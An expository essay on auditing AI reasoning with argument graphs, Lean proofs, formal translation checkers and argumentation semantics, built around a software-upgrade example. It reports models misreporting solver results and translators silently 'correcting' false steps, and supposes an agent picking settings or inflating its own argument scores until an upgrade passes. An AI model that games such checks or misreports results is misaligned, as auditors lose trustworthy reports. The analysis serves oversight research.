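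The graph has two layers, a corpus graph and an inquiry graph. A language model extracts the corpus graph from the documents, and it then stays fixed. Analysts work in an inquiry graph, whose nodes either refer to corpus nodes or are new. Several people can start from the same material and compare their results. If they find an extraction error, they mark it in the inquiry graph and leave the corpus graph unchanged, so an auditor can later see both the error and the correction.

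*GroundWork* defines thirteen operations on the inquiry graph, and the model may perform only one of them, which stores a result it has generated. The model's proposed edits take effect only when a person accepts them through an operation called PROMOTE, though a hurried analyst can promote everything unread. This rule does not cover the corpus graph, where a second pass by a model, rather than a person, checks the extracted warrants.

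The developers demonstrate the system with a medical scenario in which a researcher wants to know whether adding a redesigned version of interleukin-2, a cancer immunotherapy, to an existing treatment helps patients. The documents are four mouse studies, a large clinical trial in advanced melanoma and a review. *GroundWork* finds sixteen items for the claim and four against, but twelve of the sixteen come from the mouse studies. The only supporting item from the trial describes the reasoning behind the drug's design, not patient outcomes.

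In the trial, the combination did worse than the existing treatment alone. Tumours responded in 27.7% of patients against 36.0%, median time without progression was 4.17 months against 4.99, and the rate of severe side effects was 21.7% against 11.5%. The argument for the drug depends on the warrant that good results in mice predict benefit in patients. None of the six papers states this warrant, and *GroundWork* marks it as inferred, so the researcher can select and question it like any other node. She promotes a caution about species differences from one of the mouse papers, then narrows her claim to lower toxicity and preserved anti-tumour activity in mice.

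The format can record an assumption that no document contains. It is unclear whether it helps people notice one, because the developers wrote the scenario themselves and chose papers whose outcome they already knew.

They also interviewed a consultancy data analyst, a start-up executive, a practising attorney and an immunologist, in sessions of about an hour that included a guided tour of the system. The immunologist recognised all of Toulmin's roles in scientific papers. The executive took backing to mean an existing store of knowledge, warrants to mean inferences from it, and grounds to mean a new stimulus such as a question. These are not Toulmin's meanings, and two people who used the labels this differently would misread each other's entries in a shared record.

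All four cared about more than the role a piece of evidence played. The attorney gave a Supreme Court ruling more weight than any number of lower-court rulings, and the immunologist discounted papers that had not been peer reviewed. Building the structure also helped the analyst learn the documents, so the analyst worried that handing over that work would mean losing control. The executive wanted AI to do "a lot of remembering, but not a lot of thinking".

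Interviews with four people can reveal that a difficulty exists, as the executive's reading of the labels did, but not how common it is. Even if the four had been a random sample and none had met a particular problem, that problem could still affect about half of all such professionals (the upper 95% limit is 53%). But the developers found them through their own contacts, gave them no independent task and did not compare *GroundWork* with any other tool, so the interviews cannot show whether it improves anyone's judgement.

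### Formal proof as the limiting case

A step is deductively valid if the conclusion cannot be false when the premises are true. The simplest deductive rules have the form α₁ ∧ … ∧ αₖ → β, where ∧ means "and". A program that has every α may add β. Cerutti and colleagues use this form to translate AIF, turning each RA-node into a rule from its premises to its conclusion.

RA1 becomes the rule "if all tests passed, version 2 is safe". All tests passed, so the program derives that version 2 is safe and the check succeeds. But the same check would succeed for any RA-node, because the translation turns the inference it was supposed to check into a rule. According to the documentation of *ARGIR* (2025), a small prototype that converts text into an argument graph and then into logic, such linking rules can create vacuous proofs.

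Proof assistants avoid the problem by fixing the rules beforehand. In Lean, one of the most widely used, a user writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A theorem has the form φ₁, …, φₙ ⊢ ψ, meaning that ψ follows from the premises φ₁ to φₙ. An example is a > b, b > c ⊢ a > c, where a, b and c are real numbers. A small trusted program called the kernel checks that every step follows from Lean's rules, its axioms or theorems already proved. The proof contains every warrant, so nobody has to reconstruct one.

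The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, became an extreme case of such checking in 2026. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it on four grounds in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

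- The formal statement is the right one. It belongs to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The code proves that statement and not a lookalike. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid according to several checkers, some of them written by outsiders in other programming languages.

Vetting the statement was the part that relied on human judgement of meaning. It helped that the wording predated the proof, since *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already described a formal statement of the hypothesis. Using several checkers guards against faults in any one of them. This became more important in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding bugs in kernels, as Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche*. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized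 Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second, independently written kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations supporting them.

Understanding of the proof has come much more slowly. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Alpöge released no paper for human readers because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. As of 22 November, the guide reduced the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but proved none of them outright, relying on the Lean code instead. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, some 220 times shorter than the original, which six kernels accepted. The shorter version is far easier to recheck, but doubt about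 the proof's validity was never what made it hard to understand.

An auditor can accept the theorem without following the proof because the statement is short, specialists agree on what it means and the rules are not in dispute. The claim that the library upgrade is "safe to deploy" has no agreed formal statement, and its warrant is a generalisation with exceptions. If engineers had a formal model of the code, they could prove narrower claims, such as that the refund function never returns more than the customer paid. Someone would still have to argue informally that the model matches the real software and that the proved claims are enough for deployment.

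### When the translation is wrong

A checker examines only the formal version of an argument. Torres describes an October 2026 paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof published with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but it does not verify the written argument. Such a mismatch matters more when the goal is to check someone's reasoning, as when researchers translate a model's chain of thought into logic.

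*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) checks a chain of reasoning one step at a time. A language model turns each step into a formula, and Z3, a program that tests whether a set of formulas can be true together, checks whether the new formula follows from or contradicts the earlier ones. If it does neither, the model looks for a missing premise in the question, the source documents or common sense. VeriCoT then adds the premise, labelled with its source, and checks the step again.

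In their example, Charlie was born in 2005, and a step in the chain puts Charlie's age in 2023 at 18 or less. The birth year alone does not entail this, so the model supplies a premise from common sense:

∀x, y: age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x)

In words, a person's age in any year is at most that year minus the year of birth. The step now follows. If the step had been "at most 15", Feng and colleagues' formulas imply that it would only lack support, because an age of at most 15 is compatible with an age of at most 18. The program would then prompt the model for another premise, although Feng and colleagues write that it would have reported a contradiction.

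Their tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model.

| Type of question | Chains that passed | Correct answers among those that passed | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| Biomedicine | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| Tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Passing the check predicted a correct answer well on logic puzzles but less well elsewhere. Of the tax-law chains that passed, 13% still ended in a wrong answer. Most chains failed the check, commonly because the program found no adequate premise for some step. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the model can mistranslate a step or supply a bad premise, and that the solver cannot rule out either error.

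The library upgrade shows how a bad premise could be accepted. "Version 2 is safe" does not follow from "all tests passed", so the model might supply "if all tests pass, the version is safe" and label it common sense. The solver would accept that premise because it contradicts nothing in the chain and, together with the test result, entails the conclusion. *VeriCoT* has an optional second check in which a language model judges whether each premise is acceptable, but this does not prove the premise. A reviewer can at least see the warrant, which is now written down and marked as supplied.

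Mistranslation is harder to see, because the formula may look correct. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested for it in *FaithformBench*, using 12,784 steps from mathematical reasoning that experts had judged free of errors. They had a language model introduce a small error into each step, then gave both versions to eight translation systems. A faithful translator should turn a false step into a false formula. If a prover could prove the formula for an altered step, the translator had probably corrected the error, which they call silent correction.

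One altered step started from the equation 3ˣ = 5 and gave 51 instead of the correct result, 45. Kimina, a translator, treated x as a real number in the original step but as a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false step became a provable theorem.

All four specialised translators often made silent corrections, and those that handled correct steps best made them most often. Cornish and colleagues suggest that the cause is the translators' training, which rewards formulas that a prover can prove. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, made them much less often. A translator could still get a perfect score on the test while discarding the argument, by turning every valid step into 0 = 0 and every invalid one into 0 = 1.

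Wang and colleagues found related faults in how models handle contracts. One model, translating a clause about returning materials, added permissions and continuing obligations that the clause did not contain. They also asked five models to run the solver on the translated text and report the result. The models reported that a hypothesis was entailed or contradicted when the solver had returned neutral, at rates from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. A record that includes a solver's result should therefore take it directly from the solver's output, and keep the original sentence beside its formula so that a reader can compare them.

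They propose using the solver to help people decide on missing premises. When the solver returns neutral, it could find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the result and show only those to a lawyer. In the library upgrade, a reviewer would see only one assumption, that these tests are enough to show that version 2 is safe, and could reject it after learning that they don't cover refunds.

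## Objections, and which conclusions survive them

Rejecting one step of an argument does not settle whether its conclusion is true. If a reviewer decides that the tests are not enough to show that version 2 is safe, the maintainer's word is still evidence that it is safe, and the failed refund is still evidence that it is not. An acceptability semantics is a rule for computing which arguments a reader may accept together, based on which arguments attack which others. A reader can apply such a rule only if the record shows exactly what each objection attacks.

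### Premise, conclusion or step

Prakken (2025), in *Computational Argumentation*, a course reader from Utrecht University, sorts objections by their target.

- An undermining attack denies a premise. If the test log showed three failures, it would undermine the agent's first argument, because "all tests passed" would be false.
- A rebutting attack supports the opposite conclusion, as the failed refund does.
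- An undercutting attack denies that the premises support the conclusion, without denying either, as the objection about the refund tests does.

Rebuttals are usually mutual, since "safe" and "not safe" contradict each other, but undercuts work in only one direction. The agent's conclusion that version 2 is safe is no reason to think that the tests cover refunds, so it doesn't counter the objection that they don't.

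Critics can rebut or undercut a step only if it is defeasible, meaning that its premises create a presumption in favour of its conclusion. To reject the conclusion of a deductive step, they have to deny a premise.

### Dung's framework

The standard method for working out which arguments survive comes from Dung (1995), *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. The method ignores what the arguments contain. An argumentation framework is a pair AF = (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and attacks ⊆ AR × AR is the set of pairs in which the first argument attacks the second. There are four arguments about the library upgrade.

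| Argument | Reason | Conclusion | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All tests passed | Version 2 is safe | R |
| B | The maintainer says the change is compatible | Version 2 is safe | R |
| U | The tests never exercise refunds | The test results do not show safety | A |
| R | A user reported a failed refund | Version 2 is not safe | A and B |

A set S of arguments defends an argument if S attacks everything that attacks it. The other definitions build on this one.

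- S is conflict-free if no member attacks a member.
- S is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- S is a complete extension if it is admissible and contains every argument it defends.
- The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains.
- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

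Eight of the sixteen possible sets in the upgrade are conflict-free, and six of those are admissible: the empty set, {B}, {U}, {R}, {U, B} and {U, R}. No admissible set contains A, because U attacks A and nothing attacks U.

The procedure for finding the grounded extension starts with the empty set and repeatedly adds every argument that the set defends, until nothing changes. The first round adds U, which has no attackers. The second adds nothing, because U attacks only A, while B needs a defender against R, and R needs defenders against both A and B. The grounded extension is therefore {U}.

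The preferred extensions are {U, B} and {U, R}, and both are also stable. Version 2 is safe according to one and unsafe according to the other. Prakken calls an argument justified if every preferred extension contains it, and defensible if only some do. U is justified, B and R are defensible, and A is overruled. A company that deploys only with a justified argument for safety would hold version 2 back, but one that deploys unless a justified argument shows danger would release it.

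Stable extensions do not always exist. Suppose the first of three reviewers has evidence that the second is unreliable, the second has evidence against the third, and the third has evidence against the first. The only preferred extension is then empty, and no stable extension exists.

### Adding a preference

Suppose a reviewer holds that an observed failure outweighs testimony. B's attack on R then fails, while R's attack on B stands. The first round again adds U. The second adds R, because R's only remaining attacker is A, which U attacks. The grounded extension becomes {U, R}, which is also the only preferred and only stable extension, so the conclusion is that version 2 is not safe.

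This result depends on U, the objection about the tests. Without U, A would still attack R, the grounded extension would be empty, and the case would stay undecided. A gap in the tests is not evidence of a fault, but pointing it out removes the last argument against R.

Suppose someone then shows that the user's card had expired. This objection, argument X, undercuts R, so B has no accepted attacker left and returns to the extension. This effect is called reinstatement.

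| Record | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four arguments, no preference | {U} | {U, B} and {U, R} | Undecided |
| Observed failure preferred to testimony | {U, R} | {U, R} | Not safe |
| Testimony preferred to a single report | {U, B} | {U, B} | Safe |
| X added, with either preference or none | {U, X, B} | {U, X, B} | Safe |

The calculation is all-or-nothing. In the last row, "safe" depends on the maintainer's word alone, yet it has the same status as a conclusion supported by ten independent arguments. U removes A entirely, even though the tests still provide some evidence about ordinary payments. Recording these differences of degree requires numerical strengths.

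### ASPIC+

Dung's arguments have no contents, so someone has to specify which arguments attack which, whereas ASPIC+ derives the attacks. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken, 2014) describes it as a framework for specifying systems. Users choose a logical language, strict (deductive) and defeasible rules, premises, and an ordering of arguments by strength. Premises are either axioms, which cannot be attacked, or ordinary premises, which can. ASPIC+ then builds every argument that the premises and rules allow. Each argument is a tree that leads from premises through rules to a conclusion.

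An attack that succeeds is a defeat. X defeats Y if either condition holds:

- X undercuts Y, or
- X rebuts or undermines Y at some part Y′, and X is not weaker than Y′.

The user then applies Dung's semantics to the defeats. Preferences have no effect on undercuts. Bex, Prakken and Reed explain in *A formal analysis of the AIF in terms of the ASPIC framework* that if they did, a reader might have to accept both a strong argument and a weaker one showing that the strong argument's inference does not apply.

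The reference to Y′ prevents a less obvious error. Suppose the record continues from "version 2 is safe" to "deploy it tonight", using a company rule that outranks every other rule in the record. A program that compared the failed refund with the whole argument for deployment might accept that argument because its last rule is stronger. The same program would reject "version 2 is safe", since the failed refund outweighs the maintainer's word, so it would recommend deploying a version it had just found unsafe. ASPIC+ compares R with the part of the argument that R contradicts, so it rejects the recommendation along with the safety claim it depends on. Prakken uses an example of this form to show that a program must know how each argument is built to apply preferences correctly.

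Users also need a way to turn preferences between rules and premises into preferences between arguments. The last-link principle compares the last defeasible rules in each argument, or the premises if neither argument has a defeasible rule. The weakest-link principle compares all the defeasible rules and all the uncertain premises.

Modgil and Prakken show that the choice between last-link and weakest-link can change the conclusion. In their example, a professor snores in a university library. One rule counts snoring as misbehaviour, another lets the library deny access to people who misbehave, and a third lets professors keep their access. The rule about denying access outranks the rule about professors, and the rule about snoring is the weakest. The professor loses access under last-link but keeps it under weakest-link.

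An argument about whisky has the same form and the same rankings. A person was born in Scotland and loves fitness. People born in Scotland are probably Scottish, and Scots probably like whisky, but fitness lovers probably don't. Under last-link, the conclusion is that the person likes whisky, and under weakest-link it is that they don't. Modgil and Prakken suggest that last-link suits legal and other normative rules, where only the two conflicting rules matter, and that weakest-link suits empirical reasoning, where doubt about an early step should carry through to the end. A single record for a software release may need both principles, because whether refunds work is an empirical question and whether the company may deploy is a policy question.

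### From an AIF graph to a verdict and back

AIF stores inferences, conflicts and preferences but does not define what follows from them. *On Logical Specifications of the Argument Interchange Format*, by Bex, Modgil and colleagues, defines translations from AIF to ASPIC+ and back.

In the graph of the library upgrade, the four statements with no incoming edges (I2 to I5) become premises. Each RA-node becomes a rule, and each CA-node makes one item a contrary of another. A PA-node becomes a preference between two premises or two rules. ASPIC+ builds seven arguments from these, because each premise also counts as an argument by itself. U is the premise I4. The other three bare premises have no attackers, so every extension in the table above would also contain the test result, the maintainer's statement and the user's report, and a reader can accept everything the agent reported and still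 reject its conclusion.

The nodes and edges alone are not enough to compute this. Somebody has to add four things:

- whether each inference is deductive or defeasible,
- whether each premise is an axiom, an ordinary premise or an assumption (a premise that gives way to any attack),
- the principle for ordering arguments, such as last-link,
- the semantics.

The first two can go in the graph as labels from AIF's Forms Ontology, and the translation treats unlabelled premises as ordinary. The last two belong to whatever program evaluates the graph.

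A wrong label can reverse the verdict. If an analyst marked RA1, the step from the test results, as deductive, nobody could undercut it or rebut its conclusion. The objection about refunds would stay in the record but have no effect, and a direct translation would give the verdict that version 2 is safe.

The verdict also depends on how the analyst labels the premises. Suppose the reviewer's preference for the observed failure is a PA-node from RA3 to RA2. Under last-link, this preference is enough to conclude that version 2 is unsafe. Under weakest-link, R must also have the better premise, but the graph contains no preference between the user's report and the maintainer's statement. B's attack on R therefore still succeeds, and the verdict returns to undecided. If the analyst marks both premises as axioms because nobody disputes that the user and the maintainer made these statements, weakest-link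 compares only the rules, and the verdict is again that version 2 is unsafe.

How an analyst draws a conflict can also decide the case. In the shorter graph of the upgrade, the failed refund conflicts directly with "version 2 is safe". Bex and colleagues discuss a similar diagram, in which "the surf is dangerous today" directly opposes "I should go to the beach today". Their translation treats the objection as a one-way conflict, which succeeds regardless of preferences. Treated the same way, the failed refund would defeat both of the agent's arguments, and neither could attack it in return. The case would change from undecided to rejected, even if the analyst had only wanted a smaller diagram.

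Some information does not survive translation into ASPIC+.

- Reasons for a preference disappear, so the record would keep the reviewer's ranking of the failed refund above testimony but lose the explanation for it. An extension called E-ASPIC+ preserves such reasons.
- Reasons for or against a conflict disappear in both versions.
- Preferences between derived conclusions disappear, because the basic translation reads only those between premises or between inference steps.
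- Preferences that do not form a consistent ordering cause an error, though AIF permits them.

Translation in the other direction loses rules, conflicts and preferences that no argument uses. It also loses the ordering of whole arguments and the list of defeats, which Bex and colleagues leave for software to recalculate. They promise only that the arguments and the relations between them survive a translation through AIF. Two tools that exchange a graph correctly may still accept different conclusions.

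Bex and colleagues also prove that translating a graph into ASPIC+ and back changes only the names of its nodes, provided the graph has no reasons attached to its conflicts or preferences. However, an error in one of the printed definitions reverses preferences. The translation into ASPIC+ turns a preference for RA3 over RA2 into an ordered pair with the weaker item first, but the definition for translating back treats the first item as the preferred one. A program that followed the text literally would return a graph in which testimony outranks the observed failure, and version 2 would change from unsafe to safe. The paper's worked example has the direction right, so this is probably a misprint. A developer could catch it with a test record whose correct verdict was known, but not by checking that the returned graph was valid AIF.

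### Rerunning the calculation

Once the defeats are fixed, software can compute the grounded extension in polynomial time. Deciding whether at least one preferred extension contains a given argument is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case. Deciding whether all preferred extensions contain it is believed to be harder still. The number of preferred extensions can also grow exponentially with the size of the framework. For example, twenty separate pairs of arguments that attack each other produce 2²⁰ preferred extensions, more than a million.

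Researchers have compared programs for these problems since 2015 in the International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation (ICCMA), as Lagniez, Mailly and colleagues (2021) describe in *Design and Results of ICCMA 2021*. ICCMA's *Solvers* page lists seven entries in the main track of the 2025 competition, and Wallner (2026) announced the final results in *ICCMA 2025*. The competition requires a common input format, so an auditor could run one framework through several independently written solvers, as mathematicians check a Lean proof with several kernels.

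A file that holds only Dung's framework would not be enough for an audit. It lists the arguments and only those attacks that remain after somebody has applied the preferences. In the second row of the table above, B's attack on R would be missing, and the auditor could not tell whether a reviewer had overruled it or nobody had entered it.

### Whether the verdict is arbitrary

If one graph can produce several verdicts, a critic may conclude that the mathematics only makes whatever answer somebody wanted look rigorous. Different semantics do give different verdicts, even for cautious readers. In an example from Prakken, Brigt Rykkje was born in the Netherlands, which suggests he is Dutch, but has a Norwegian name, which suggests he is Norwegian. Nobody is both, and people of either nationality tend to like ice skating. Grounded semantics accepts neither argument, so it does not support the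 conclusion that he likes skating. But every preferred extension contains an argument for that conclusion, so a reader who requires only that will accept it. A record of the upgrade would have the same structure if two incompatible explanations of the failed refund both implied that the refund code needed repair.

Developers also have not settled on one kind of framework. *Argumentative XAI* (Čyras, Rago and colleagues, 2021), a survey of systems that use argumentation to explain AI outputs, describes ten kinds, which differ in the relations they allow and in how they evaluate arguments.

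Prakken replies that different semantics capture different senses in which a conclusion can be justified, and that the right one depends on the purpose. A judge deciding whether a suspect is guilty should accept only what holds under every way of resolving the conflicts. A software agent with two incompatible goals can reasonably choose one to pursue. Approving changes to a payment system is closer to the judge's task.

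The semantics also disagree in fewer cases than the objection suggests. Dung identified conditions under which they coincide. In a finite framework, they coincide if no chain of attacks leads back to the argument it started from. In the upgrade example, grounded, preferred and stable semantics all agree once the reviewer states a preference. That preference, the labels on the steps and the way the analyst drew the conflict each affected the verdict more than the choice of semantics did.

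People who weigh evidence in prose make the same choices, usually without stating them. A reviewer who writes that "on balance" version 2 looks safe has ranked the maintainer's word above the failed refund, but a reader may not notice the ranking. A formal record lets a critic dispute it directly. Still, an agent could try several settings until one approved the upgrade, then record that setting openly. The company therefore needs to specify the semantics and the ordering principle in its release policy before the agent starts, and to require a reason and a named author for each preference added later. The record must include the semantics, the ordering principle and the preferences, along with the labels on premises and steps, or an auditor cannot tell what "accepted" means.

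## Strength and confidence as numbers

Dung's semantics has no degrees of strength, but numerical scores can add them. A reviewer might score the test results at 0.8 and the maintainer's statement at 0.6, and a program could then compute how strong the case for version 2 remains after counting the failed refund against it. However, 0.8 can mean several things, and the program will return an answer whichever one the reviewer meant.

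### What the number may mean

The maintainer's statement could reasonably have four different scores. The values here are invented.

| Meaning | Question | Score for the maintainer's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a claim is true | Did the maintainer say this? | 1.0, because the release notes contain it |
| Strength of support | If it is true, how far does it favour the conclusion? | 0.4, because a compatible version can still mishandle refunds |
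| Reliability of the source | How often is the maintainer right? | 0.9, if nine of the last ten such statements held up |
| Reported confidence | What number does the model write when asked how sure it is? | 0.85 |

All four scores could be correct at once. If a format has a single field called "strength", the writer has to pick one meaning or blend several. An auditor who finds 0.6 in that field cannot tell whether to check the release notes, the maintainer's history or the agent's prompt.

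The theory of weighted arguments deliberately leaves open what an argument's strength means. In *Acceptability Semantics for Weighted Argumentation Frameworks*, Amgoud, Ben-Naim and colleagues write that a basic strength may represent, for example, a probability, the certainty of the premises, trust in the source, users' votes or the importance of a value. They propose principles for computing with any of these. But a principle that suits one kind of strength may not suit another. *An abstract and structured account of dialectical argument strength* measures strength by the number of ways opponents could successfully attack an argument, and shows that most of the principles in the literature fail for that measure.

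### Quantitative bipolar frameworks and DF-QuAD

A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) adds support relations and numerical strengths to Dung's framework. It is a quadruple ⟨A, R⁻, R⁺, τ⟩, where A is a finite set of arguments, R⁻ is the set of attacks, R⁺ is the set of supports, and no pair of arguments belongs to both R⁻ and R⁺. τ assigns each argument a base score between 0 and 1, which is its strength before its attackers and supporters are taken into account. A gradual semantics is a rule for computing each argument's final strength, also between 0 and 1.

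One common rule is DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate. For an argument with base score v₀, it has three steps.

1. Combine the final strengths of the supporters: vₛ = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₘ), or 0 if there are none.
2. Combine the attackers in the same way to get vₐ.
3. Move the base score by the difference. If vₛ is larger, the result is v₀ + (1 − v₀)(vₛ − vₐ). If vₐ is larger, it is v₀ − v₀(vₐ − vₛ). If they are equal, it is v₀.

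Suppose "version 2 is safe" starts at a neutral 0.5. The test results support it with strength 0.8 and the maintainer's statement with 0.6, and the failed refund attacks it with 0.7.

- Supporters: 1 − (0.2 × 0.4) = 0.92
- Attackers: 0.7
- Result: 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.92 − 0.7) = 0.61

Rago, Toni and colleagues designed the DF-QuAD rule, in *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates*, to fix a fault in an earlier rule, QuAD. Under QuAD, adding one very weak supporter to an option with very strong attackers and no other supporters could raise its strength from 0 to a fairly high value. DF-QuAD removes this jump, but Rago and colleagues still found uses for both rules, depending on the application.

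The result of 0.61 is not a 61% probability that version 2 is safe. DF-QuAD returns the base score whenever the two sides balance, so a claim with strong evidence on both sides can end at 0.5, the same score as a claim with no evidence. The rule also treats every supporter as a separate reason. If the agent cites the maintainer's release notes, changelog and forum post as three supporters of 0.6 each, the result rises from 0.61 to 0.64, although all three rest on one person's opinion.

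Quadratic energy, a gradual semantics that adds strengths together instead of multiplying them, gives 0.66 for the same scores. Amgoud and colleagues show that some differences between semantics reflect incompatible aims. When one argument has a few strong attackers and another has many weak ones, a semantics can satisfy only one of three principles: put quality first, put quantity first, or let one compensate for the other. They suggest putting quality first where expertise matters, so that one Fields medallist outweighs three students, and quantity first in a debate about which YouTuber is most popular. For a payment library, one reproducible failure should probably outweigh several vague complaints.

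### An objection with no place to go

The example so far leaves out the objection that the tests never exercise refunds. Suppose this objection has a strength of 0.5. It applies to the step from the test results to safety, but attacks in a QBAF can only target arguments, and the step is an edge. The nearest available target is the premise "all tests passed".

- The premise: 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4
- Supporters: 1 − (0.6 × 0.4) = 0.76
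- Result: 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.76 − 0.7) = 0.53

A fall from 0.61 to 0.53 is plausible for this objection, but the record behind it is wrong. It halves the strength of "all tests passed", even though nobody disputes that the tests passed. If an auditor checked the log and set the premise to 1, the attack would still reduce it to 0.5. Any other claim that relied on the premise, such as "the agent followed the testing procedure", would also lose strength.

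Pointing the objection at "version 2 is safe" gives almost the same number, 0.535, but makes a different mistake by counting a gap in the tests as evidence of danger. If the objection were the only argument in the graph, it would lower the claim's value from 0.5 to 0.25, even though someone who knows only that the tests skip refunds has learned nothing about whether refunds work.

A writer could instead use one node for the whole argument, "all tests passed, so version 2 is safe". An attack on that node is legitimate, and 0.4 is then the strength of the argument. But the record no longer holds the test result as a separate item that an auditor can confirm.

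Edge weights are a better repair because they put the doubt on the link instead of the premise. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (2025) defines a QBAF in which each attack and support also has a weight between 0 and 1. If the premise keeps its 0.8 and the link to safety gets a weight of 0.5, the link contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the result is again 0.53. But the reason for the weight, that the tests skip refunds, still has no node that somebody could answer. Recursive frameworks, such as those in *Cyclic Supports in Recursive Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (2024), let an argument attack a support. *Higher-Order Quadripolar Argumentation Framework and Encoded Semantics* (2026) extends the idea to three kinds of support. A format for auditing needs to give an objection a target and record its effect as a number.

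### Argumentative LLMs

A person chose the scores in the worked example. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2025) had a language model supply both the arguments and the scores, then used a fixed rule to determine the verdict. Their method, ArgLLMs, has three stages.

1. Generation. A prompt asks the model for one short argument supporting the claim, and another asks for one attacking it. The model may answer "N/A" if it finds nothing convincing. At depth 1 the graph has the claim and these two arguments. At depth 2 each of the two gets its own supporter and attacker, for seven nodes in all.
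2. Scoring. A separate prompt asks the model how likely each argument is to be valid, from 0% to 100%. The claim itself gets either a neutral 0.5 or a score from the model.
3. Calculation. DF-QuAD computes the claim's final strength, and the program labels the claim true if the result is above 0.5.

The scoring prompt has two criteria, how well the argument supports or refutes its target and whether the argument is accurate, so the score combines truth with strength of support. For example, "All tests passed" would get one number for both whether the tests passed and how strongly that supports the target.

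The experiments used 500 claims, half of them true, from each of three datasets. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim contains claims that take several steps of reasoning to judge, and MedClaim comes from medical board exams. The baselines were a direct true-or-false question, a request for a confidence score alone, and a chain of thought. The table gives accuracy at depth 1 for the two strongest models tested. Newer models have long since overtaken both.

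| Claims and model | Direct question | Confidence alone | Chain of thought | ArgLLM, neutral start | ArgLLM, model's own start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulClaim, GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| StrategyClaim, GPT-4o mini | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| MedClaim, GPT-4o mini | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| MedClaim, GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

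Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLMs perform comparably with chain of thought, but this holds only when the model also gives the claim a starting score. From a neutral start, accuracy was 4 to 12 points lower than when the model was asked directly. With the model's own starting score, accuracy was at most 2 points higher than the confidence score achieved without any arguments. So in these rows accuracy depended mostly on the model's initial score for the claim. The starting score also largely determines the result in their example, a claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The supporting argument scores 0.85, the attacking one 0.70, and the claim ends at 0.75. From a neutral start DF-QuAD would give 0.575, so the claim must have started at about 0.71.

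A test with a more recent model gave a worse result. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) used 2,186 questions about real discussions, such as which side won a debate or whether the petitioner won a Supreme Court case. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74.38% correctly when asked directly and 65.69% through a depth-1 ArgLLM with a neutral start.

Their own method reached 78.41%. It generates arguments from each speaker's viewpoint, scores each argument separately from its link to the claim, and takes the claim's starting score from a second model built to return probabilities. Merging the two argument scores into one, as ArgLLMs do, lowered the result by 1.69 points, which is some evidence for storing truth and support in separate fields. Starting claims from a neutral score lowered it by 3.66 points. The second model alone scored 76.99%, so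 the arguments added 1.42 points. Where that model's confidence was at least 80%, the arguments corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

### Correcting a score

Besides their accuracy, ArgLLMs have the advantage that a person who disagrees with a verdict can try to change it by adjusting an argument's score or adding an argument. Freedman and colleagues call an argument "pro" if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and "con" if the number is odd. They prove that under DF-QuAD, raising a pro argument's score or adding a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and that doing the same with a con argument never raises it.

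- Base score contestability: raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the claim's final strength, and raising that of a con argument never raises it.
- Argument relation contestability: adding a pro argument never lowers the claim's final strength, and adding a con argument never raises it.

If a reviewer learns that the card in the failed refund had expired and cuts the strength of that attack from 0.7 to 0.1, the strength of "version 2 is safe" rises from 0.53 to 0.83. A correction may also have no effect. If the failed refund had a strength of 1, the combined attack would already be at its maximum, and a report of a second failure would not change the claim's strength. Quadratic energy satisfies stricter versions of both properties.

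These guarantees about direction protect an honest reviewer from perverse results, but they work equally well for an agent that raises the scores of its own arguments until the upgrade passes. Freedman and colleagues also call the graph a faithful explanation because the rule computes the verdict from it, but the arguments and scores may not reflect the model's actual reasons.

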